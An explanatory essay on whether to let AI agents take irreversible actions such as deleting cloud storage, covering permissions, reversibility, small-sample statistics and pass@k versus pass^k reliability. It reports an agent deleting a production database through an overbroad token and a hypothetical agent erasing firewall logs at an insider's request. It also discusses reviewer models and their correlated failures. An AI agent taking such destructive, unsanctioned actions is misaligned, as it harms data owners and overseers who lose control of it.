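# Impressive demonstrations and the decision to give AI agents irreversible permissions

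## Agents, permissions and actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to act on other software. It runs commands, changes databases, sends messages and sometimes spends money. People who deploy agents have to decide which of these actions an agent may take without a person checking first. In the simplest case, a team has watched an agent do a hard job well, and someone suggests letting it do the same job unattended on the live system.

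Suppose the team works at a small company that rents computers and virtual disks, called volumes, from a cloud provider. Sangubotla explains in *Delete unused Amazon Elastic Block Store (Amazon EBS) volumes* that shutting down a machine on Amazon's cloud normally detaches its volume without deleting it, so unused volumes pile up wherever engineers often start and stop machines. The company pays for every one. It gives an agent access to a test account with a few hundred volumes and asks it to clean up the unused storage. The agent reads the logs, works out which projects have ended, keeps two volumes that looked unused but supplied data for a monthly report, and deletes the rest. The team now has to decide whether the agent should run every night on the account that holds the customers' data.

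### How an agent comes to be able to delete something

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a workable one: an AI system with tools that let it take actions. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as "list volumes" or "delete volume". The model cannot delete anything by itself. It writes a request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and gives the details. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request. An overnight cleanup might take several hundred tool calls.

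Some software always sits between the model and the disk, and it can block the model's requests. Here, a permission is whatever the agent is technically able or allowed to do. It can come from a setting, a person's approval, or a credential the agent can access.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, illustrates how permission settings work. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program asks the user before running most commands in manual mode. In auto mode, a second model reviews commands instead of the user, and a bypass mode removes nearly all checks. Interactive terminal sessions now normally start in auto mode, so new users can end up with an agent that rarely asks for permission even though they never chose that setting. The reviewing model blocks some actions by default, including mass deletion on cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the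 session. Users can also write rules that allow, deny or ask about particular tools. Anthropic stresses that the program enforces these rules whatever the model attempts. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never touch production", affects only what the model tries to do.

An approval is narrower, since a person looks at one pending call and lets it through. In auto mode, a user can also approve a blocked action in conversation, but the message has to name the action and the specific thing at risk, and it usually covers only that action.

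A credential is a secret, such as an access token or a key, that a service accepts as proof that the caller may act. The hosting company Railway issues several kinds of token. The broadest gives access to everything in every workspace the account belongs to, while a narrower one gives access to a single project, and its owner can limit it to, say, the test environment. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, admits that the easiest way to use its product produced tokens with more access than the work required. In April 2026 an agent used one of these tokens, stored on a developer's machine, to delete a customer's production database, although nobody had decided to give the agent that power. A team that wants to know what its storage agent may delete must check the keys on the machine as well as the settings page.

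The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, states that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In one hypothetical case, an agent that installs software patches has write access to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The phrasing of the request is realistic. OpenAI's system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex warns that instructions as plain as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. "Clean up the unused storage" is a similar instruction, dangerous almost entirely because the agent may misjudge what is unused.

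### What makes a deletion final

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost with the existing means of recovery. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives nearly the same definition, an action for which no compensation exists or the cost of compensation is prohibitive. The definition includes cost because a company has effectively lost a disk if a forensic laboratory could reconstruct it only for more than the company is worth. The means of recovery matter even more, because they depend on the environment in which a command runs, and nobody can identify them from the command alone.

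AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a counterpart to the storage agent that doesn't use AI. An automatic rule finds volumes that have been detached from any machine for 32 days or more, takes a snapshot of each (a saved copy of the contents) and then deletes the volume. If a deletion was a mistake, the owner can restore the snapshot to a new volume. AWS also publishes a procedure for deleting a single unused volume, in which the snapshot is optional. Without a snapshot, a mistaken deletion loses the data permanently unless another copy exists.

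The agent also must not be able to delete the copy. AWS notes that the automatic rule's rollback fails if someone has deleted the snapshot. An agent assigned to remove unused storage might do exactly that, because an old snapshot of a deleted volume looks very much like unused storage. It could delete volumes on Monday and their snapshots on Thursday, each step defensible on its own, and any volume deleted by mistake could then not be restored.

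The reversibility of an agent's actions can change even if the agent does not. Until late April 2026, users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API (the interface that programs, including agents, use) took effect immediately. Railway then announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that API deletions now wait 48 hours too. A team that tested an agent on Railway in March and again in May could have seen identical behaviour but faced quite different risks.

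*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist. Whoever made the change must already have the authority to write the earlier state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A snapshot that only the finance director can open meets the first condition but not the second. The second condition is stricter than most teams need, since they can presumably call the director, but it suits an agent working alone at night when no one is available to help.

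Undoing an agent's changes can cause further damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole snapshot of files that somebody else had edited after the agent, they recovered the original contents but lost the later work. A merging procedure kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes unresolved. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, but also destroyed a row added afterwards. The researchers chose these small artificial cases to test particular claims, so the results don't indicate how often this happens. They do show that having a backup isn't always enough to undo an agent's actions without losing other work.

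A backup cannot undo some actions. If the storage agent emails the list of files it is about to delete to the wrong customer, the company can erase its own copy of the message, but the recipient still knows what was in it. Payments are less clear-cut, since a refund may return the money without repairing whatever the payment set off. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores actions on a graded scale. An action with an exact inverse scores high. One that can be only partly undone, such as a booking with a cancellation fee, scores lower, and one that uses something up or has effects outside the system scores zero. A chain of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so ninety-nine recoverable deletions and one email score zero.

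Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, but forbidding them can stop agents from finishing their work, because quite often the task requires an irreversible step. Kang and colleagues tested something close to a ban by putting a gate in front of six models doing simulated customer service. The gate refused any change that scored below 0.80. The average task score rose in eight of the eighteen pairings of model and business area. One weak model improved from 0.29 to 0.47 on airline tasks, but the strongest fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 in retail. The scores measure completed tasks and not prevented harm, so the gate may still have been worthwhile in some cases.

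A gate of this kind also depends on actions being labelled correctly, which is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. In that review, 75 labels matched the draft and 67 were changed to harder to undo. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see the result and who could carry out the recovery. Sufi was the only reviewer and also a co-author, so these figures don't measure the labels' accuracy. They do suggest that a tool can't be labelled reliably without specifying the setting in which it is used.

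### Capability, reliability and severity

The demonstration in the test account showed that the agent is capable of telling an unused volume from one in use. It did not establish how reliably the agent will do so for the next two hundred volumes, or how severe the consequences of a mistake would be. A good demonstration makes it tempting to treat proof of capability as an answer to the questions of reliability and severity.

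In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy, a distinction they borrowed from fields like aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy did. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when acting on its own. With an assistant, a person has a chance to catch mistakes before they take effect.

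The per-attempt failure rate is the share of attempts at a given kind of task that fail. Suppose one in every thousand of the storage agent's deletions is wrong. That is probably fine for a team that needs to clear forty volumes once. But on a live account where the agent deletes two hundred volumes a night, the same rate produces a wrong deletion about every five nights. The agent's exposure, the number of times it will take an action in which a failure could do harm, is much higher there. Whoever changes the schedule from "once" to "nightly" multiplies that exposure, and may not think of the change as a safety decision.

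Most of those wrong deletions will do little harm, such as losing someone's old experiment. But one of the live volumes holds the customer database, and deleting it would be much worse than the typical failure. The risk from such rare, severe outcomes is called tail risk, and experience is a poor guide to it. At the rate above, the agent makes about seventy wrong deletions a year. If one in five hundred of them hits the database, the first year's record will most likely contain about seventy minor losses and no disaster.

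Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the rare catastrophes of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. In their customer-service tests, the most recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. However, their severity scale is rather forgiving. It gives a mild violation a weight of 0.25 and a severe one a weight of 1, so losing the customer database counts only as much as sorting four lists incorrectly, although it is much worse.

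Keeping a snapshot in a separate account doesn't make an agent fail less often, but it makes each failure less damaging, which is often easier for a team to arrange. It also affects how much a team can rely on a trial run. AWS advises customers to try its automatic rule on development and test volumes, and to extend it to production as they grow comfortable. That seems reasonable for a rule that applies the same 32-day test everywhere and saves a copy first. The storage agent has to interpret "unused" afresh each time, and Abdelwahab points out that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift, so good results in a test account are weaker evidence that the agent will be safe in production.

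The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval where errors would be serious, such as when deleting critical records. The people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would have made the storage team's discussion unnecessary.

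## What one successful demonstration proves

The storage team has watched its agent clean up a test account once, and the agent did it well. How much the team can conclude depends on how it came to see that success. In the simplest case, nobody picked the run for its result. The team decided to run the agent once and would have paid just as much attention if the run had gone badly.

### One run that nobody selected

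At 95% confidence, one successful cleanup rules out only success rates below 5%. By convention, statisticians rule out a success rate at that confidence level if an agent with that rate would do this well less than 5% of the time, and an agent's chance of getting a single run right is its success rate. The team could still have seen this success from an agent that botches nine cleanups in ten.

That 5% is a lower bound and a poor best guess. To make a best guess, the team has to start with some opinion about the agent. The simplest is a uniform prior, which gives every success rate from 0 to 100% the same weight before the run. After the success, a rate of 80% has twice the weight of a rate of 40%, because it made the success twice as likely. The best guess is the weighted average of all the rates, which is two thirds.

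Starting from a uniform prior, n successes in n attempts give an expected success rate of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is two thirds after one success, 92% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Most of the two thirds comes from the prior, since the formula gives one half before the agent has attempted anything. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used this formula to judge how far to trust a development method that had worked every time so far, and concluded not very far, because n is usually small.

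### Counting clean attempts

More attempts help, and the arithmetic is short. Call the per-attempt failure rate f. If attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate that the team cannot yet rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger n, f is roughly 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small.

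The last column below applies each limit to an agent that deletes 200 volumes a night.

| Attempts, all successful | Highest failure rate not yet excluded | Rule of three (3/n) | Wrong deletions at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use | 190 a night |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 52 a night |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 6 a night |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 2 a night |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 every 5 nights |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 every 50 nights |

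Medicine has the same problem when a small trial produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact formula for that case and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients were unharmed. In their example, a cancer drug causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence only that the rate is now below 31%.

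The figures in the table are upper limits, so an agent with a hundred clean attempts may well be far better than 97% reliable. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the result can be higher than the true frequency. A team that treats the limit as a forecast will reject some good agents. But with this kind of evidence, the team can lower the limit only by collecting more clean attempts, and it needs ten times as many for each tenfold reduction.

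It is also easy to get n wrong, because n should count only the agent's chances to make the mistake that worries the team, which is deleting a volume that looks unused and isn't. The storage agent deleted a few hundred volumes without a mistake, but nearly all of them really were unused, and an agent that deleted everything in the account would have been right about them too. The team therefore can't use the row for 300 to conclude that the failure rate is at most about 1%. The test account gave the agent only two chances to make the mistake, the two volumes that supplied the monthly report, and with n = 2 the limit is 78%. Even 2 is probably too high, since both volumes fed the same report and an agent that noticed one would probably notice the other.

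### Picking the success to show

Now suppose an engineer tried the agent several times and showed the team one run that worked. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is reported in benchmarks as pass@k. Over ten tries, an agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of at least one success, and an agent that succeeds a tenth of the time has a 65% chance.

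Suppose a team has an agent that succeeds on either 99% or 50% of attempts, and considers the two equally likely. If an engineer makes one attempt and would show the result whether or not it succeeded, a success is about twice as likely to come from the better agent (0.99/0.50), so the team should be 66% confident that it has that one. If the engineer makes ten attempts and would show any success among them, the better agent is almost certain to succeed at least once, and the worse one has a 99.9% chance of doing so. A success then favours the better agent by only about 1.001 to 1, and the team should be 50.02% confident that it has the better agent.

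A failure is much more informative than a success. A single unselected failure is fifty times as likely to come from the 50% agent as from the 99% agent, and it takes six unselected successes to outweigh it. The team therefore most needed to see the runs that the engineer left out.

An engineer who shows only the successful run can correct most of the misleading impression by saying how many runs failed, which is usually easy to do. "This was the tenth try, and the first nine failed" tells the team almost everything it needs to know, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would practically never fail nine times in a row.

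Honest reports of success can still mislead. Suppose twenty teams in a large company each try an agent once on some awkward job, and the agent succeeds a tenth of the time. There is an 88% chance that at least one team gets a good result. That team truthfully tells its colleagues that it tried the agent once and it worked. The teams whose attempts failed have little to report and go back to doing the job by hand.

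Some older product videos did more than select a successful attempt. In 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving itself to the company's offices in Palo Alto. Reuters reported in January 2023 that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, had testified that the car followed a route mapped in advance and that drivers had intervened during test runs. A test car had also hit a fence in the company's car park during an attempt to show it parking itself. Viewers needed to know about the interventions and the crash to judge how reliable the car was, but the video didn't show them. For a December 2023 video, Google prompted its Gemini model with still images and text, though the model seemed to respond aloud to a presenter's drawings and gestures as he made them. That video would not be evidence about live conversation however many times the model succeeded, because it was doing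 a different task.

### A demonstration with a denominator

Selecting which results to show is still common in 2026, even when the results are genuine. In the summer OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as a selection of ten results on long-standing open problems. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, relayed the company's figure of less than $2,000 for each solution, but added that there was no news of how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. That omission doesn't weaken the ten proofs, but without the number of problems attempted, readers couldn't estimate how likely the model was to solve another.

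In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000, so the 372 are 9.3% of the total. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%, so complete solutions come to roughly 6% of the problems it tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) noted that this was a broader test than the company's earlier solution of a single famous problem, on which it had spent millions of dollars of computing.

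The 9.3% is an average over problems of very different difficulty, so it would be a bad estimate for any particular one. The attempts also differed in procedure. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). But Leech and colleagues note that one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a cleaner but far smaller test. In February, the company ran a model on all ten problems of a challenge that outside mathematicians had written. Since others had fixed the list, OpenAI couldn't leave out a problem that went badly without people noticing.

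A 9% success rate on open research problems is extraordinary. The same rate would be catastrophic for a storage agent, and the difference has little to do with how hard the tasks are. When a model fails to solve a research problem, the problem stays open and the company loses some computing time, so mathematicians can use the successes and ignore the failures. A storage agent's failures damage someone's data, so the team that deploys it can't ignore them.

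In the mathematics release, the closest equivalent to a wrong deletion is a manuscript published with a fatal error. At least three manuscripts had one, and OpenAI withdrew them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count fourteen more that needed repairs. A single sign error caused all three withdrawals by breaking an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Because a manuscript is easy to withdraw, publishing at this speed was a reasonable risk.

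### What happens over a month

The selection formula also gives the risk from exposure, with failures in place of successes. If each action fails with probability f, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

At the earlier rate of one wrong deletion per 1,000, an agent that makes 200 deletions a day has an 18% chance of making at least one wrong deletion on the first day, a 75% chance by the end of the first week, and a 99.8% chance within 30 days, after 6,000 deletions. To have a 95% chance of making no wrong deletions in those 30 days, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 117,000. An engineer who deleted 40 volumes by hand in the same period, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, would have a 96% chance of making no mistake.

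Littlewood and Strigini looked at the same problem from the other end, asking what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no prior opinion, they derive the probability that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t without one:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after thirty clean nights the storage team has even odds of thirty more. Its chance of a clean year is about 8%, and it would need 570 clean nights to be 95% confident that the next thirty will be clean. I suspect most teams would expect better odds after a good month.

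### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

These figures all assume that the attempts are independent, the tasks are of the same kind, and the agent doesn't change. In real deployments, each assumption is false fairly often.

Mistakes are not independent when one misreading causes many of them, as the sign error did. Suppose the storage agent still gets one deletion in a thousand wrong on average, but makes its mistakes twenty at a time, because it decides that a live project has ended and deletes all of that project's volumes. This now happens on about one night in a hundred. The chance of any mistake within 30 days drops from 99.8% to 26%, so about three quarters of month-long trials will show no mistakes, even though the customer loses a whole project when the agent does fail.

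The same job can be harder in a live account than in a test account. If an agent wrongly deletes one in ten of the volumes that look unused but aren't, it has an 81% chance of making no such mistake in a test account with two of them. At the same error rate, the chance is 4% in a live account with thirty. Littlewood and Strigini argued that ordinary software, too, is only reliable relative to a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in a different one. Test results can predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use, and those in a tidy test account probably aren't.

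A new model, a rewritten prompt or an extra tool can also change how the agent behaves, so a record of 3,000 clean deletions applies only to the version that made them. The same is true of an instruction added to correct a mistake, though people naturally carry on counting after adding one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the harm from a bad fix has no upper bound. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards without trouble.

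A less obvious assumption is that someone can tell a success from a failure. If the agent deletes a storage volume that only the annual audit uses, the team will record that night's run as a success and may not discover the mistake until the audit.

### How far testing can go

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of this kind of evidence decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

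Most of what the storage agent does is far from that region. One wrong deletion every five nights is frequent enough for a team to measure within a few months. But if one in five hundred of those wrong deletions hits the customer database, that happens only once in 500,000 deletions. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high takes about 1.5 million deletions without such a loss, or some twenty years at 200 a night. So a team can test for the ordinary mistakes and still learn almost nothing about the one that could close the company.

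Simulation can shorten the wait. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. In their example, a system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs 1.3 years of testing, while a fast flight-control system needs more than a million years. The storage agent looks like a good candidate, since a team could run hundreds of copies on simulated accounts. But something also has to judge whether each deletion was right, which Butler and Finelli observe often takes longer than the test itself. After two decades of cheaper computing, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that far longer tests had become feasible, but testing was now limited by whether anyone could trust the test equipment and the program that marks the answers. Even a million simulated nights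 will not reveal that the agent deletes the annual audit's volume if the people who build the simulated accounts never think of the audit.

Another workaround is to have a second model review every deletion. If the agent is wrong once in a thousand times and the reviewer misses one mistake in a thousand, only one deletion in a million will be bad, provided the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others for every version. Similarly, if the agent deletes a customer's volume because it is named "old-test-2", the reviewer may well approve the deletion for the same reason. A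 second check probably still helps, but a team cannot calculate how much by multiplying the two error rates.

Measuring reliability can still be useful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. He also thinks quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that even sympathetic readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show. They had set none, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence testers can gather about it.

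### The case for demonstrations

One genuine success shows that an agent can do a task, even if that success was selected from many failures. If an AI system finds a correct proof of a theorem, it refutes the claim that no AI system can, whether it failed on ten other problems or on 3,600. For the storage team, a real run in which the agent traced two obscure volumes to a monthly report is a good reason to spend money on proper trials, which the team might reasonably have skipped otherwise.

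Good evidence from elsewhere can also reduce the number of trials a team needs. A fuller version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula includes the observer's prior beliefs, which in the simplest case count as extra nights without failure. Suppose the team has grounds for a prior worth 540 clean nights, perhaps from another company's records of the same agent on very similar accounts. It then needs only 30 clean nights of its own to reach the 570 required for 95% confidence that the next 30 will be clean, which saves a year and a half of testing.

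But nearly all of that confidence came from the prior. The team was already 94.7% confident before its own trial, and the thirty nights added 0.3 points. Anyone who wants to rely on a short trial therefore has to defend the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that it needs a scientific foundation. They were unimpressed by the usual justifications, because software engineering had a long history of strong claims for particular methods with little evidence. A record from similar systems is evidence only to the extent that the systems are similar, and they knew of no convincing way to measure that.

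## Succeeding once and succeeding every time: pass@k and pass^k

For a given task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits an engineer who tries an agent ten times and keeps the best run, while pass^k suits a team that runs the agent on live data every night and needs every run to work. With a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate, but they diverge quickly as k grows. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, its pass@8 is above 99.99% and its pass^8 is 17%.

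pass@k became standard in research on code generation after Chen, Tworek and colleagues used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It fits programming because a computer can run each candidate program against a set of tests. If one program in eight passes, the researcher keeps it and throws away the other seven, which cost only computing time.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The agent talks with a simulated customer and uses tools to issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations in a company's database. A real company can't serve a customer eight times and keep the best result, so every attempt counts. The 2024 scores are now only of historical interest because the models are long out of date and, as Rabanser and colleagues note, a later check found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline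 tasks, including wrong reference answers.

The same job can call for either measure, depending on what happens to the bad attempts. If the storage agent only drafted ten lists of volumes to delete, and a reliable checker picked a correct one, pass@10 would be the right measure and a mediocre agent might be good enough. But the storage team has no program that can tell which volumes are still in use, and such a program would make the agent mostly unnecessary. The team's agent deletes volumes as it goes, so pass^k is the right measure for it. Trying again can fix a failed booking that had no side effects, but it can't restore a deleted volume.

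### Two agents that average 80%

Two agents can have the same average success rate but different pass@k and pass^k. For example, agent A might succeed 80% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8, averaged over tasks | over 99.99% | 80% |
| pass^8, averaged over tasks | 17% | 80% |
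| Chance of succeeding on eight tasks drawn at random, one attempt each | 17% | 17% |

The two agents are the extreme cases. For any agent with an average success rate of a, the average pass^k is between a^k and a. It equals a^k when all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and a when the agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest.

People often overlook the last row. pass^k measures repeated attempts at the same task, but most deployed agents face a stream of different ones. If eight customers bring eight different problems, agent B does no better than agent A, because each problem has a one in five chance of being one that agent B can't handle. A high pass^8 therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will satisfy eight customers in a row.

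Agent B is still usually the better choice. Rabanser and colleagues point out that when an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, its developers can look for the cause and keep it away from those tasks in the meantime. Agent A's failures aren't confined to such a set, so its developers can't avoid them by withholding particular tasks.

But repeating a test can't reveal agent B's weakness unless the test includes a task that the agent fails. A storage agent that always deletes the annual audit's volume could still have a pass^30 of 100% on a test account that has no such volume.

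### Estimating the measures from a few runs

Nobody knows an agent's true success rate on a task, so researchers run the task n times, count c successes and estimate both measures from those two numbers:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The second formula gives the chance that k runs, drawn at random without replacement from the n recorded runs, were all successes. The first gives the chance that at least one of them was a success. Researchers calculate the estimate for each task and then average over the tasks. If they pooled the runs from all tasks first, agent B would look exactly like agent A.

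*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a short introduction for people who build agents, gives a shortcut for pass^k, (c/n)^k, which raises the observed success rate to the power k. The shortcut's result can be far from that of the first method. For eight successes in ten runs and k = 8, the shortcut gives 0.8^8, or 17%. The first method gives C(8, 8)/C(10, 8). There are 45 ways to draw eight runs from ten, and only one of them avoids both failures, so the answer is 1/45, or 2.2%.

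Ten runs are too few to put much confidence in either figure. The table shows the estimates the two methods would produce if the agent's true success rate were exactly 80%, which would make its true pass^8 16.8%.

| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | C(c, 8)/C(10, 8) | (c/10)^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 6% or less |
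| Average over many sets of ten | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The formula with C(c, k) is unbiased, meaning that its average over many sets of runs is the true value. The shortcut overestimates on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the eighth power far more than an unlucky set lowers it. This makes the unbiased formula better for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. But for a single task with ten runs, it can return only 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, none of which is close to 16.8%.

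*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and explains the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. This overinterprets the figure, because the unbiased estimate is useful for averaging but is a poor prediction for one agent. Someone who starts from a uniform prior and then sees eight successes in ten should put the chance of eight more successes at 17%, which happens to match the shortcut. Even that figure is very uncertain, because eight successes in ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with true success rates from 44% to 97%, and so with a pass^8 from 0.2% to 82%.

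Agarwal and colleagues at PayPal also ran real tests, giving a customer-support agent several tasks, each with four kinds of simulated customer, such as an impatient one and an anxious one. They repeated every combination 16 times. The agent succeeded in 88% to 94% of runs when checking whether a customer could get a refund, but its pass^8 was only 23% to 50%. The ends of each range differ by just one failure in 16 runs. One failure gives a pass^8 of 50% and two give 23%, so a single unlucky conversation can more than halve the score.

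Two other tasks, paying a bill and withdrawing money to a bank account, had a pass^8 of 100% with every kind of customer. But 16 runs of one combination without a failure are too few to confirm that figure. By the calculation behind the rule of three, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 17%, at which the true pass^8 would be about 22%. A team can measure pass^k well only when k is much smaller than the number of runs.

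### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to measure agent reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. One was the airline part of τ-bench, limited to the 26 tasks that had passed the check for errors. The other was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps.

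They ran each task five times. Where possible, they set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word, to zero, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. They also tried five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and changed details like date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. A second model checked the records for broken rules.

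From these runs they calculated twelve scores in four groups, each between 0 and 1:

| Group | What the scores measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the kinds of action taken, in the order of actions, and in time and cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined measure called the Brier score |
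| Safety | How often the agent follows the rules, and how serious its violations are |

Outcome consistency is the score closest to pass^k. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, the task scores (2p − 1)². The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 0.36 on every task and agent B would score 1. An agent that never succeeded would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. With only five runs per task, the score also tends to be too high, and an agent like A would average about 0.49 rather than 0.36.

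Every model had low outcome consistency. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and the newest models weren't reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a problem and so vary more. If so, a storage team that upgrades to a more capable model might improve its agent's average performance but make the agent harder to predict.

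Most of the agents recovered from timeouts and malformed tool responses, but some lost accuracy when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Rewording reduced accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because τ-bench leaves an agent only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does less damage, whereas on the open web it can lead the agent to an entirely different search. An agent that has reliably handled "remove unattached volumes" may behave differently when a colleague asks it to "get rid of disks nobody is using".

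Newer models were clearly better calibrated. If their confidence averaged 80%, they succeeded roughly 80% of the time. But on GAIA, their confidence scores were no better than older models' at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and some were worse. This matters for a common safeguard, in which an agent acts alone when its confidence is high and asks a person when it is low. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task could be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which tasks to check.

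The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, and excludes safety. Over the 24 months of releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

### One model's figures

Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of the project's public dashboard, reports that GPT-5.2 succeeded in 60.3% of runs and had an outcome consistency of 0.795. Its overall reliability was 0.81, which put it tenth of 15 agents. The dashboard lists as many agents as the paper covers, so it apparently doesn't include models released since the summer.

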